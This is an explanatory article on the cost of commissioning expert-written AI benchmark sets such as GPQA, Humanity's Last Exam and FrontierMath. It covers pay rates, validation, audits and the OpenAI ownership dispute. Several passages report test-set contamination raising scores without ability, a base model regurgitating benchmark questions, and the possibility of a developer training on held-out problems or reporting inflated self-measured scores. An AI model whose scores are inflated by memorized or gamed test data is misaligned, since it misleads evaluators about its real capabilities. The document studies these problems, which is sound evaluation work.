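# What expert-written question sets for testing frontier AI cost to commission

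## What a commissioned question set is and what its price includes

A question set, which researchers also call a benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions with reference answers that a person or program uses to mark an AI model's output. Companies that build the strongest AI models use these sets to measure what each new system can do, and so do outside evaluators at universities, nonprofits, testing firms and government institutes. For the hardest sets, they pay specialists to write questions that current models get wrong and other specialists to check the work.

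Three sets supply most of the public evidence on price.

GPQA, released in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a library of AI tests hosted by the British government's AI institute. Most evaluators use only the "Diamond" subset of 198 questions. Expert validators (specialists who attempted other people's questions) answered each of these correctly, and no more than one in three non-experts did.

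Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled it in 2024 and 2025. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) credit nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

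FrontierMath, which the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced in November 2024, consists of 338 original mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

### Why evaluators pay for new questions

Exam papers and practice tests with known answers are plentiful and nearly free, but AI companies train their models on web text that includes those questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways test questions get into training data. Crawlers copy the files of a published set, or they pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat its questions. Some developers also add test questions on purpose.

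Direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four downloadable base models, meaning models that have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to produce 34.6% of GPQA's main set, about 155 questions, word for word with the options and correct answers. It also produced 6.9% of MMLU, an older set of exam questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects. The other three models reproduced no GPQA question in full. The researchers counted only exact copies, so they would have missed a model that had absorbed a paraphrase.

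Leaked questions raise scores without raising ability. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers gave a mid-sized model extra training on data that included six test sets, three times over. It averaged 53.3% on those sets, against 42.5% for the same model after a similar amount of clean training. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained small models on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition mathematics problems. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models did no better than models that had never seen the set. These models had at most 344 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading system, so the size of the effect may be different in larger models.

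Even a set that never leaked becomes less useful as models learn to solve it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as saturated when the best models score near the top of the achievable range and are statistically indistinguishable. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 widely used sets showed high or very high saturation. The saturation of MMLU prompted HLE. CAIS's call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, said that models had gone from random guessing to the ceiling on MMLU within a few years. GPQA has since become saturated too. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, dated September 2026, the top five models are within 1.5 percentage points of one another, a difference of three answers out of 198.

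### Public and private sets

A commissioner has to decide early whether to publish the questions. Anyone can download a public set, rerun a developer's tests and report a faulty answer, but crawlers can also copy the questions, which may then end up in training data. If the owner keeps the set private and releases only scores and perhaps a few samples, the questions stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

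GPQA is public. The HLE organizers published 2,500 questions and held back others to check for memorization. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones has probably memorized some of the public ones. Epoch AI has published twelve FrontierMath problems and normally reports scores on the rest.

A company may have access to a "private" question set used to test its own models. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50 of these, for which it was to receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI acknowledged in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that a verbal agreement kept the other 250 out of OpenAI's training.

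It is also unclear how much longer a question set stays useful if it is kept private. Akhtar and colleagues found private sets about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 sets they examined were private, too few to settle the matter.

### The life of a question

**Drafting.** The writer, a specialist in the subject, supplies the question, a short reference answer and a full solution. A sample GPQA question reproduced by Inspect Evals gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy gaps would let a physicist tell them apart. A state that lasts 10⁻⁹ seconds has an energy uncertainty of a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one option is larger than that. A search engine will find the principle but not the answer. For HLE, writers had to submit original questions with a single answer that other experts would accept. CAIS warned them that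 a question was probably too easy if a random undergraduate could understand it.

The organizers screen each draft by testing it on current AI models and drop it if the models answer correctly. For HLE, every model on the panel had to get a short-answer draft wrong. On a multiple-choice draft, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 drafts passed.

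**Validation.** A validator then attempts or reviews the question to test whether it is correct, clear and hard. Attempting a question takes much longer than reviewing it. GPQA's validators answered the questions. HLE's reviewers, who all had graduate degrees, scored drafts from 0 to 5 on a rubric and were told that the average review would take three to five minutes. The organizers did not expect them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

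**Revision.** The comments go back to the writer, who adds a missing definition or tightens the wording. A question that passed the screening can fail it after revision. According to the HLE instructions, models often get a question right once someone cleans up its mathematical notation. The organizers had to discard any short-answer question that a model got right.

**Acceptance.** An accepted question has passed screening and review and entered the set. In HLE's second round of review, the organizers and a smaller group of reviewers, picked for the quality of their earlier reviews, chose which questions to keep. Under a piece rate, the writer earns a fixed payment when each question is accepted.

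**Audit.** Accepted questions can still have wrong reference answers, so a careful owner checks the finished set for these and for faulty wording. Phan and colleagues invited the public to report errors, recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. FrontierMath's largest audit came a year and a half after the benchmark was announced. AI models first flagged about a third of the problems as suspect, according to the notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The audit ended in June 2026 with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the set.

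**Retirement.** Vals AI, a testing firm, no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. Epoch AI also keeps a collection of unsolved mathematics problems and, under the rules in its *About FrontierMath*, withdraws each problem as soon as an AI or a human solves it. The HLE organizers planned a gradual handover to a second version, HLE-Rolling, which takes in corrections and new questions.

### What the money buys

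Each of these steps costs money, and so does managing the project. The last column of the table is a judgment about common practice, not a count.

| Cost item | What it pays for | In the published figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' pay | Questions, reference answers, solutions | Usually |
| Validators' pay | Attempts and reviews | Sometimes |
| Failed drafts | Work on questions that never enter the set | Only if writers earn by the hour or by the draft |
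| Recruitment | Finding and vetting specialists | Rarely |
| Project staff | Organizing, final review, software | Rarely |
| Secrecy measures | Access controls, agreements, held-back questions | Rarely |
| Model runs | Screening drafts | Rarely |
| Later correction | Audits, repairs, replacements | Rarely |

The commonly cited figure for HLE is its prize pool, which went to question writers. It is the only amount of money in Epoch AI's short description of the set. The reviewers' time, the audits and the organizers' salaries are additional costs.

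Staff time can also limit how fast a project moves. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said in the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that he reviews every problem contributed to the collection of unsolved problems, and called this a limiting factor. Secrecy takes less work, but the work is ongoing. Epoch AI puts a CAPTCHA in front of its records of model answers to keep bots out, and shows FrontierMath records only for public problems.

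Model runs add to the price because there are so many of them. HLE screened drafts with images on a panel of four models and text-only drafts on a panel of six. If every logged attempt went to the whole panel, screening took at least 280,000 model answers, which another model had to mark. Whoever uses the finished set pays separately to run it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each AI system $300 per problem on 68 open problems, or up to $20,400 per system.

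Funders tend to pay for corrections separately from the original commission. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the development of FrontierMath as an OpenAI engagement in 2024/25 and the data audit as another in 2026. Between the two, in March 2025, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements". Counting only the original contract as the price of FrontierMath would leave out the two later items.

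There may be an economic reason for this pattern. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat recruitment, question design, validation, adversarial testing, contamination audits and updating as one investment. They argue that a private producer spends too little on it because most of the benefit of a trustworthy set goes to other people. This conclusion depends on the assumptions of a theoretical model, with no spending data to support it, but it is consistent with a market in which upkeep depends on one-off grants and contracts.

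### Cost per usable question

To compare sets that pay in different ways, one needs a measure that takes in all of these items:

**cost per usable question = (pay for all drafts + pay for all checks + fixed costs) ÷ questions that are correct and hard enough**

The cost per usable question is total spending, including money spent on failed drafts, divided by the number of usable questions. Suppose a developer pays *d* for each of *N* drafts and *k* to check each one, and has fixed costs *F*. If a share *a* of the drafts is accepted and a share *c* of the accepted questions is sound, each usable question costs (*d* + *k* + *F*/*N*) ÷ (*a* × *c*). Because the two shares are multiplied, a project with middling rates for both can pay several times the contract price for each usable question.

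In a hypothetical example, a developer commissions 100 drafts at $200 each and pays for all of them, spending $20,000. The developer accepts 40, but an audit then finds wrong answers or faulty wording in ten of those, leaving 30. Writers' pay alone therefore comes to $500 per accepted question and $667 per usable one. Checking each draft at $50 and spending $5,000 on staff and model runs raises the total to $30,000, or $1,000 per usable question. Without the audit, the developer would assume all 40 accepted questions were usable and report a cost of $750 each.

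If the same contract paid $200 only for accepted questions, the writers' bill would fall to $8,000 and the full cost per usable question to $600. Writers would then go unpaid for their work on the sixty rejected drafts, and specialists who expect this will ask for a higher rate. A question that is hard enough for this year's models may also be too easy for next year's.

*FinInteract* (2026) reports the cost per candidate and per accepted question for a real question set, though AI models wrote its 173 questions about company filings. Model fees were $0.035 for each candidate passage. Only 11.3% of the candidates led to an accepted question, so the fee per accepted question was $0.31, about nine times as much. By its figures, roughly half of the money was spent on candidates that failed.

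Their total excludes pay for the people who spot-checked 10 to 20% of the accepted questions. If each check took five minutes at an assumed $30 an hour, it would cost $2.50, or $0.25 to $0.50 per question when averaged over the whole set. Even this light human review could therefore cost more than all the model fees combined.

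## Estimating the price from expert hours

A commissioner who has no quotes yet can estimate a price from working time. The method is to list everyone who will handle a question, put down the minutes each of them needs, and multiply the total by an hourly rate:

**price per question = hourly rate × (writing time + time for all checks)**

The result corresponds to *d* + *k* in the earlier formula, the pay for one draft and its checks. Rejected drafts, faulty answers and fixed costs add to this amount.

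### The hours behind GPQA

GPQA is a useful example because its lead author, David Rein, explained the budget in a blog post hosted by NYU. The set cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting Rein's salary, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein also gave a rounded breakdown of the time spent per question. The last column below shows the cost of that time at $100 an hour.

| Step | People | Minutes each | Total minutes | Cost |
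|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1 | 30 | 30 | $50 |
| Expert checks | 2 | 15 | 30 | $50 |
| Non-expert checks | 3 | 20 | 60 | $100 |
| Total | 6 | | 120 | $200 |

Writing takes a quarter of the time and checking takes the rest. Half of the money goes to the non-experts, skilled people from outside the question's field. Their attempts show whether a question is hard for an outsider, but are weak evidence of whether the reference answer is right. The two expert checks test the answer, and the writer revised the question after the first check. A commissioner who measures difficulty another way, such as by testing the question on AI models, could drop the non-experts and pay for one hour instead of two.

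Dividing the $120,000 by the 448 questions of the main set gives $268 each. Dividing it by the 198 Diamond questions instead gives $606.

The $268 is a third more than the $200 in the table. At $200 each, 448 questions would cost $89,600, about $30,000 less than at $268. Part of that difference presumably went on questions that the organizers later filtered out. The breakdown is also approximate, since Rein says the actual times were a bit different but averaged roughly two hours.

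The non-experts spent over 35 minutes on each question, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. Using 35 minutes instead of 20 raises the total from 120 minutes to 165. A commissioner who pays by the hour would then owe $275 per question. With a fixed payment of $200, the workers' effective rate would fall to about $73 an hour. Commissioners would benefit from timing a few people on sample questions before choosing between the two arrangements.

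Rein's salary, which is not priced here, could also add substantially to the cost. If organizing such a set took one researcher a year, at an assumed salary of $100,000, the salary would add $223 to the cost of each main-set question.

Spending more time on each question would reduce mistakes, but Rein thinks it could push the total cost into the high six figures or even seven. At $100 an hour, $1 million would pay for about 22 hours on each of 448 questions. On a fixed budget, more time per question means fewer questions. At the same rate, $120,000 buys 1,200 hours, enough for 600 questions at two hours each or 150 at eight hours each.

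A smaller set gives noisier scores. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical error due to which questions happened to be sampled) is about two percentage points with 600 questions and four with 150. To distinguish two models a few points apart, a commissioner may therefore do better with more questions and lighter checks, as long as the checks still catch most wrong answers in the answer key.

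Higher pay may not attract the best specialists. According to Rein, most people with the deepest expertise already have good jobs and are not looking for extra income, so organizers have to rely on these experts' wish to contribute to AI evaluation.

### Hourly pay in 2025 and 2026

Expert platforms still offer rates close to GPQA's. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, offered $100 an hour plus performance bonuses in a 2025 listing, *Biology PhD (Virus Trial)*. Applicants needed a PhD and at least five years in a laboratory. The job was to take part in a study of how AI helps specialists solve biology problems rather than to write questions, so the rate is evidence only of the price of a biologist's time.

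Mercor's 2026 listing *Biotechnology Expert* is more relevant because the work includes writing a problem from a real development program and its reference answer. Most contracts in the field have paid $110 to $125 an hour, or $220 to $250 per question at GPQA's two hours per question. These figures are the specialist's pay, and the client's bill is higher if the platform adds a fee. Two listings from one company, for different jobs, are too few to show that rates have risen.

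Biologists sometimes accept a fixed fee that could work out to a much lower hourly rate. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for biosecurity research, the researchers wanted human scores to compare with the models' scores. They paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience $200 per finished task, with a limit of five hours. That works out to $100 an hour for a task finished in two hours and $40 an hour for one that takes all five.

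Disclosed rates in law are lower. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, reports paying the equivalent of about $25 to $40 an hour for preparing its material and $40 to $60 for validation by legal experts. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a 250-prompt test of whether a model's legal answers have proper legal backing, and budgets 125 to 250 expert hours for it, or half an hour to an hour per prompt. At DLawBench's rate for legal experts, each prompt would cost $20 to $60 and the whole set $5,000 to $15,000, not counting the time needed to save copies of the legal sources and write guides for the reviewers. Difficult items account for much of the spread, since legal review and adjudication may add 20 to 40 minutes to each.

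An outsider can use the same arithmetic to estimate what someone else spent. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) does this for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. For each occupation, the researchers calculated:

**30 tasks × 5 reviews × 109/60 hours × mean hourly wage**

The total across all occupations was $566,296, or $429 for each of the 1,320 tasks. At an average wage of $47 an hour, that implies about 12,000 hours of review. If the reviewers had charged $100 an hour, the same work would have cost $1.2 million.

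The calculation leaves out the time spent writing the tasks, and its figure of 109 minutes per review comes from a different job, reviewing a model's output on a finished task. The researchers have low to medium confidence in the estimate and consider it a likely lower bound. It still shows that repeated review can add substantially to the price, since five reviews at 109 minutes each take about nine hours per task, on top of the writing time.

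### Why many academic sets cost far less

Some academic teams have reported paying a few dollars per question, and a few paid less than one dollar. Most of these sets cannot be used to price a new GPQA, because their experts did less work than GPQA's.

*MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well search systems find documents that help answer expert questions, many of which came from an existing set. Annotators, most of them undergraduate or graduate students, earned a base rate of $7 an hour for judging which documents were relevant. Each question took an annotator ten minutes and a validator four, so the pay came to about $1.63 per question.

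GPQA's $200 per question is about 122 times as much because its hourly rate was 14 times as high and each question took almost nine times as long.

*KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to draft questions and answers about Korean law, which law graduates and students then corrected and rated. Each person received 100,000 won (about $75) for 20 revisions and 60 ratings, estimated at two and a half hours of work, or $30 an hour. Each draft needed one revision and three ratings, which cost $3.75. Of the 280 drafts, 226 reached the final set, which raises the price to at most $4.65 per accepted question. GPQA's questions cost more mainly because they took 16 times as long, while its hourly rate was only about three times higher.

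Experts still have to check a machine draft, even a good one. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 health consultations from an existing set to Japanese medicine. A model proposed changes to the marking criteria, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. For each case, one specialist still went through the whole draft, and two more physicians reviewed the result.

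The cost of having specialists write new material depends heavily on the country. For *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers and graduate students at Chinese universities wrote multiple-choice questions about AI papers. A writer earned 30 yuan per question, plus 30 if a colleague could reach the answer from the quoted evidence. A second colleague then tried the question with the paper alone. The writer earned another 30 yuan if this took more than 20 minutes, or 60 if the second colleague answered incorrectly. The project cost about 50,000 yuan for 403 questions, or 124 yuan each (roughly $18 at seven yuan to the dollar).

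This scheme pays writers most when the last checker fails, which can happen because a question is hard or because it is faulty. The evidence check partly guards against faulty questions. Writers also had to revise a good deal to earn their pay, since 67% of questions failed the first test on AI models and 38% failed the first evidence check.

The Chinese legal experts who worked on *PLawBench* (2026) had all passed the national legal qualification exam, and they spent an average of three hours on each item, even longer than GPQA's contributors spent on a question. *PLawBench* puts the labor cost at over 100 yuan per question. If the true figure is close to 100 yuan, that is about $14 per question and less than $5 an hour. *DLawBench* paid its experts roughly ten times that hourly rate, although its staff also worked partly with Chinese legal materials. Published academic rates are therefore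 a weak guide to what another specialist will charge.

Doctors' pay in the published sets can be lower still. For *BANTMEDQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted on Facebook and asked ten doctors to answer them. Each answer took two to three minutes and earned the doctor 20 taka. Two other doctors rated it for 5 taka each. After the team dropped every answer that either rater rejected, 1,804 of 2,000 remained, so an accepted answer cost 33 taka, or less than 30 US cents. Across answering and rating, the doctors still earned slightly more per hour on average than a newly hired government physician. The researchers left out any question that a general practitioner could not answer with full confidence, so the price does not apply to advanced specialist questions.

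It is easy to miss how little expert time a per-item payment can cover. *ProMedical* (2026) reports paying licensed physicians with at least five years of practice $4 for each item they judged, and describes this as well above the usual rate for text annotation. But at the $100 an hour that GPQA's experts earned, $4 pays for less than two and a half minutes.

Credentials explain much of the variation in hourly pay within a single country. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese data company supplied undergraduates at $7 an hour and two experts with master's degrees in law at $15. The undergraduates wrote 800 short legal consultations in 80 hours, at a cost of 70 cents each. Both experts then reviewed every consultation, which took a total of 30 hours and added 56 cents to the cost of each.

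In South Korea, *KoBLEX* paid $30 an hour for legal knowledge, while *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) paid $8.83 an hour for converting existing documents into structured text. Of the 23 annotators who did the conversion, 20 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. The work took eight business days and cost about $14,000.

### Problems that take a day or more

Two hours per question is too little for research-level work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one takes a world expert about a day or less to solve without AI. Many contributors changed the conditions of a calculation they had already published instead of starting afresh. For one such problem, about spacetime near a black hole, a co-author of the original paper still needed about a day to adapt the calculation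 and get the new answer. At $100 to $125 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $800 to $1,000, excluding the cost of checking the result.

The paper lists the problem contributors as authors, which fits Rein's point about motivation. A researcher with a secure job may value a publication more than a day's fee.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) let contributors to *Soohak* choose money, authorship or both. The collection of mathematics problems, built for a South Korean government AI competition, has 702 easier questions and a "Challenge" set of 340 graduate-level and research-related ones. Contributors told the organizers that a Challenge problem often took a day or more, while the easier ones took much less time.

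Payments ran from $36 to $3,623 per accepted question. At $100 an hour, the lowest payment covers about 20 minutes of work and the highest covers four and a half working days. The five highest earners received a total of $68,000. Most of them were faculty members who wrote for the Challenge set.

The organizers set aside $260,000 for these payments. They bought 112 of the Challenge problems in bulk from another project and paid individually for the other 930 questions. If the whole pool went to those 930, the average payment was about $280. This is close to GPQA's $268 only by coincidence, because the average mixes quick questions with very slow ones. A Challenge problem takes a day's work, and $280 would pay for less than three hours of it.

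*Soohak* also provides rare information about costs beyond the writers' pay. Government funding for the project was about $550,000, and the contributors' pool was a little under half of that. The project also included recruitment, manual review, professional editing of every question's translation between Korean and English, and the first round of model tests. Doubling the writers' pay would have given a close estimate of the total here, but one project cannot establish a general rule.

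### A table for a first budget

The table below combines the disclosed times and rates. The first two rows describe work on existing questions or machine drafts. The science and research rows use Mercor's 2026 rate for biotechnology, which may be wrong for other fields. We assume that checking a research problem takes one hour if a second expert only reads the solution, and a full day if that expert solves the problem independently.

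Recruiting experts adds to the cost of their hours. In an FAQ for question writers, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered $200 for referring a specialist who supplied at least five questions good enough to keep. That adds $40 per question if the specialist supplies only five. Mercor pays referrers a fifth of the recruit's earnings, capped at four times the recruit's hourly rate, so the most it pays for referring a biotechnologist on $125 an hour is $500.

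The budget is a row's price multiplied by the number of drafts, not the number of questions wanted. If half of the drafts are accepted, 200 questions require 400 drafts, which cost $100,000 at $250 each.

| Work | Hours per question | Hourly rate | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students annotate an existing question and check it (*MRMR*) | 0.23 | $7 | $1.63 |
| Law graduates or students correct a machine draft and rate it (*KoBLEX*) | 0.125 | $30 | $3.75 |
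| Legal prompt with expert review | 0.5–1 | $40–60 | $20–60 |
| Graduate-level science question, two expert checks | 1 | $110–125 | $110–125 |
| The same, plus three non-expert checks of 20 minutes | 2 | $110–125 | $220–250 |
| The same, with non-experts taking 35 minutes | 2.75 | $110–125 | $303–344 |
| Research problem, one day to write, one hour to review | 9 | $110–125 | $990–1,125 |
| Research problem, one day to write, one day to solve independently | 16 | $110–125 | $1,760–2,000 |

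## Paying by the accepted question under contract

A commissioner who pays writers for their time also pays for rejected drafts. Under a piece rate, the commissioner pays only for accepted questions, at a price per question set before work starts. The best-documented example for research-level questions is the contract Epoch AI offered mathematicians in 2024.

### The offer to mathematicians

In its job advertisement *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, Epoch AI sought up to three mathematicians with a doctorate or equivalent knowledge. A full-time writer would receive a flat $2,000 a month, plus $300 to $1,000 for each question that met the criteria, depending on its difficulty. Epoch AI expected the work to take four to six months and each full-time writer to contribute 30 to 100 questions. Based on a pilot, it estimated that a full-time writer would earn about $10,000 a month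 on average.

The advertisement describes the same kind of problem as FrontierMath's but does not name the set. Epoch AI was advertising a similar post in October 2024, a month before it announced FrontierMath.

The figures are consistent with one another, though they fit a four-month project better than a six-month one. To earn $10,000 a month, a writer needs $8,000 in bonuses on top of the flat payment, which takes 8 questions at $1,000 each or about 27 at $300. That comes to 32 to 107 questions over four months, close to the advertised 30 to 100, and 48 to 160 over six months.

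At that level of earnings, the flat payment adds 25% to each bonus, so the writer receives $375 instead of $300 for an easy question and $1,250 instead of $1,000 for a hard one. If a full-time month has 160 hours, the writer earns $62.50 an hour and can spend 6 hours on each easy question or 20 on each hard one.

Mathematicians on commercial platforms earn similar amounts. Mercor offered $50 to $85 an hour for original olympiad-style problems in a 2025 listing, *Math Competition Problem Writer*. In 2026, it offered $72 to $80 an hour for writing and checking problems based on diagrams and graphs. Both rates are well below the $110 to $125 an hour for biotechnology, which the table in the previous section also used for research problems. At $72 to $80 an hour, a nine-hour problem would cost $648 to $720 instead of $990 to $1,125. But these listings are not for research mathematics, so the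 lower estimate may be too low.

The FrontierMath rates also don't show the cost of checking separately. Writers had to review one another's questions for originality, difficulty and correctness, and the advertisement lists no separate fee for this. If the flat $2,000 was pay for reviewing, at $62.50 an hour it would cover 32 hours a month, which is four hours for each of 8 hard questions or a little over one hour for each of 27 easy ones. A commissioner who copied the $300 to $1,000 scale but hired separate reviewers would pay for those hours as well. Four hours at Mercor's 2026 rate would add about $300 to the price of a hard question.

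The arrangement may also have affected the quality of the reviews. Writers earned nothing extra for reviewing carefully, and working on a colleague's problem took time away from writing questions that paid a bonus.

### Estimating the bill for 300 problems

FrontierMath's base set, Tiers 1 to 3, originally had 300 problems. At the advertised rates, payments for these problems would total $90,000 to $300,000.

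The true figure is probably well inside this range, because the set mixes easy and hard problems. According to Ericson and Rute's *Open open benchmarks* (2025), an online discussion among mathematicians, about a quarter of the problems are at olympiad or undergraduate level. If 75 problems earned $300 each and the other 225 earned the full $1,000, the payments would total $247,500. At an average of $500, they would total $150,000. Three full-time writers would add $24,000 to $36,000 in flat payments over four to six months.

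These rates may not apply to everyone who contributed. In *FrontierMath*, their announcement of the set, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) credit over 60 mathematicians, far more than could have held the three advertised posts. The others may have worked part-time on the same pay scale or negotiated their own terms.

In January 2025, a commenter in an online discussion estimated that the whole project had cost $400,000 to $2 million. The calculation had three cases:

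- **Low:** $100,000 for a project lead and 1,000 problems at $300 each.
- **Middle:** the same lead, 1,000 problems at $500, ten full-time writers on $2,000 a month for three months, and 30% for overhead such as taxes.
- **High:** the same lead, 1,000 problems at $1,000, sixty full-time writers for three months, and 50% for overhead.

The estimate's count of 1,000 problems is wrong for FrontierMath. It probably comes from *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, Epoch AI's advertisement for someone to lead the creation of about 1,000 problems, from high-school competition to graduate level. Epoch AI described FrontierMath there as a separate but related project. The estimate's figure for the lead's pay also seems to come from this advertisement, which offered $200,000 a year for about seven months, or about $117,000 in total, so it is only a stand-in for the lead's pay on FrontierMath.

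The high case's 60 full-time writers are also implausible, because each would have written only five problems, while Epoch AI expected at least 30 from a full-time writer. The table first replaces the problem count and then limits the full-time writers to three.

| Case | 1,000 problems | 300 problems | 300 problems, at most three full-time writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $400,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
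| Middle | $858,000 | $403,000 | $348,000 |
| High | $2,190,000 | $1,140,000 | $627,000 |

The corrected range is about $630 to $2,090 per problem. Question payments make up a little under half of the total in all three cases, as contributors' pay did in *Soohak*. This agreement is weak evidence because the share here depends on guesses about overhead and the lead's salary.

The estimate excludes a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, which measured how well people do on such problems. Each participant in the competition received $150 for four and a half hours, and the best performers shared $10,000. The estimate also excludes the harder Tier 4 problems, for which Epoch AI offered rewards of $7,500, and the cost of correcting the set in 2026.

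The actual total is not public. Epoch AI gives amounts for most of its grants but not for the OpenAI contract. Knowing the cost might not reveal the price, because Epoch AI aims to charge clients at least as much as industry consultants would. It spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research.

### What OpenAI bought

As the owner of the 300 problems, OpenAI received all the solutions except 50, which Epoch AI chose at random and withheld, according to a conflict-of-interest statement by Besiroglu and colleagues.

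Epoch AI said in January 2025 that it kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It cannot show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company was involved.

OpenAI can therefore run the problems on its own models, including unreleased ones, whenever it wants. A competitor has to rely on Epoch AI's tests and cannot see the private questions its model got wrong.

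### The dispute over disclosure

Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but did not receive it in time. No model had then solved more than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of 25.2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. Epoch AI did not say at the time that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

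A contractor who writes as meemi made the matter public in January 2025. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email or use common online editors. The contractor believed most of them thought only Epoch AI would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, according to Fortune (2025). In its formal statement a few days later, Epoch AI accepted more of the blame. The contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them did not know. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors this before they agreed to take part. When it later invited mathematicians to a meeting to write Tier 4 problems, it named OpenAI as the funder and described OpenAI's access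 to the questions.

Mathematicians disagreed about how serious the episode was. In a discussion that included Ericson and the AI researcher Jason Rute, Kevin Buzzard felt he had been tricked into telling the journal *Science* that progress on the set would mean the end for mathematicians. OpenAI announced its score soon after he made that comment. Rute thought people were being too hard on Epoch AI. He argued that researchers had for years loosely trusted OpenAI and Google not to train on public test questions, and that early access to FrontierMath did not seem a good reason to stop trusting them.

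### How ownership affects pay

The secrecy may have kept the price down because, as meemi pointed out, many people will accept less from a nonprofit than for a project OpenAI has commissioned. If so, a company recruiting under its own name would not get rates as low as $300 to $1,000. There are no figures on how much more it would pay.

A higher fee might not persuade some specialists to take part. Levine, a mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath, guessed from the beginning that a company was behind it, most likely OpenAI. He thought the project offered a worse balance between AI safety and AI capabilities than his other research, and drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it. He later thought that staying had been the right decision.

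Lars Ericson suggested in the online discussion that mathematicians could build open question sets with no secrecy agreements and no pay. Rute answered that either choice is awkward, because some people think payment creates strange incentives and others think not paying is exploitative. He could not get anyone to translate MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, into the proof language Coq. One person told him that a team should be paid to do it properly, and he thought that might be right because the translation into Lean 4, another proof language, is full of mistakes.

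Ownership can also make a funder willing to pay more. A developer that owns the questions can use them to compare versions of a model during development, which a donor who only wants published scores doesn't need to do. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. A nonprofit that insists on keeping the questions may have to find a donor or sell access to several companies.

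Epoch AI owns its collection of unsolved problems outright and has tried selling access to the programs that check solutions. Any company can buy access, but so far only OpenAI has. The project's main cost is again mathematicians' pay, and Epoch AI has only one customer to help cover it.

### How ownership affects trust

The withheld solutions were supposed to allow an independent test of OpenAI's models. The economist Paul Romer thought them nearly worthless for this purpose. OpenAI has the problem statements and, as he points out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, could pay other mathematicians to solve them. This would be cheap for an AI company. If each problem took a specialist two days at $125 an hour, all 50 solutions would cost $100,000.

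Romer's argument is about what OpenAI could do, and there is no evidence that it did so. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. meemi found this plausible for o3, because OpenAI had the problems only briefly before announcing the model, but expected the company to use them to develop later models.

Other developers do not have the same access, so comparisons among their models are still fair, and the doubt mainly affects comparisons between their models and OpenAI's.

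Access also lets the owner publish its own scores, which can differ greatly from an outsider's. OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used more computing time or better supporting software, and it tested on 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290. This doesn't imply cheating, but anyone who saw only the 32% would have expected too much of the publicly available model.

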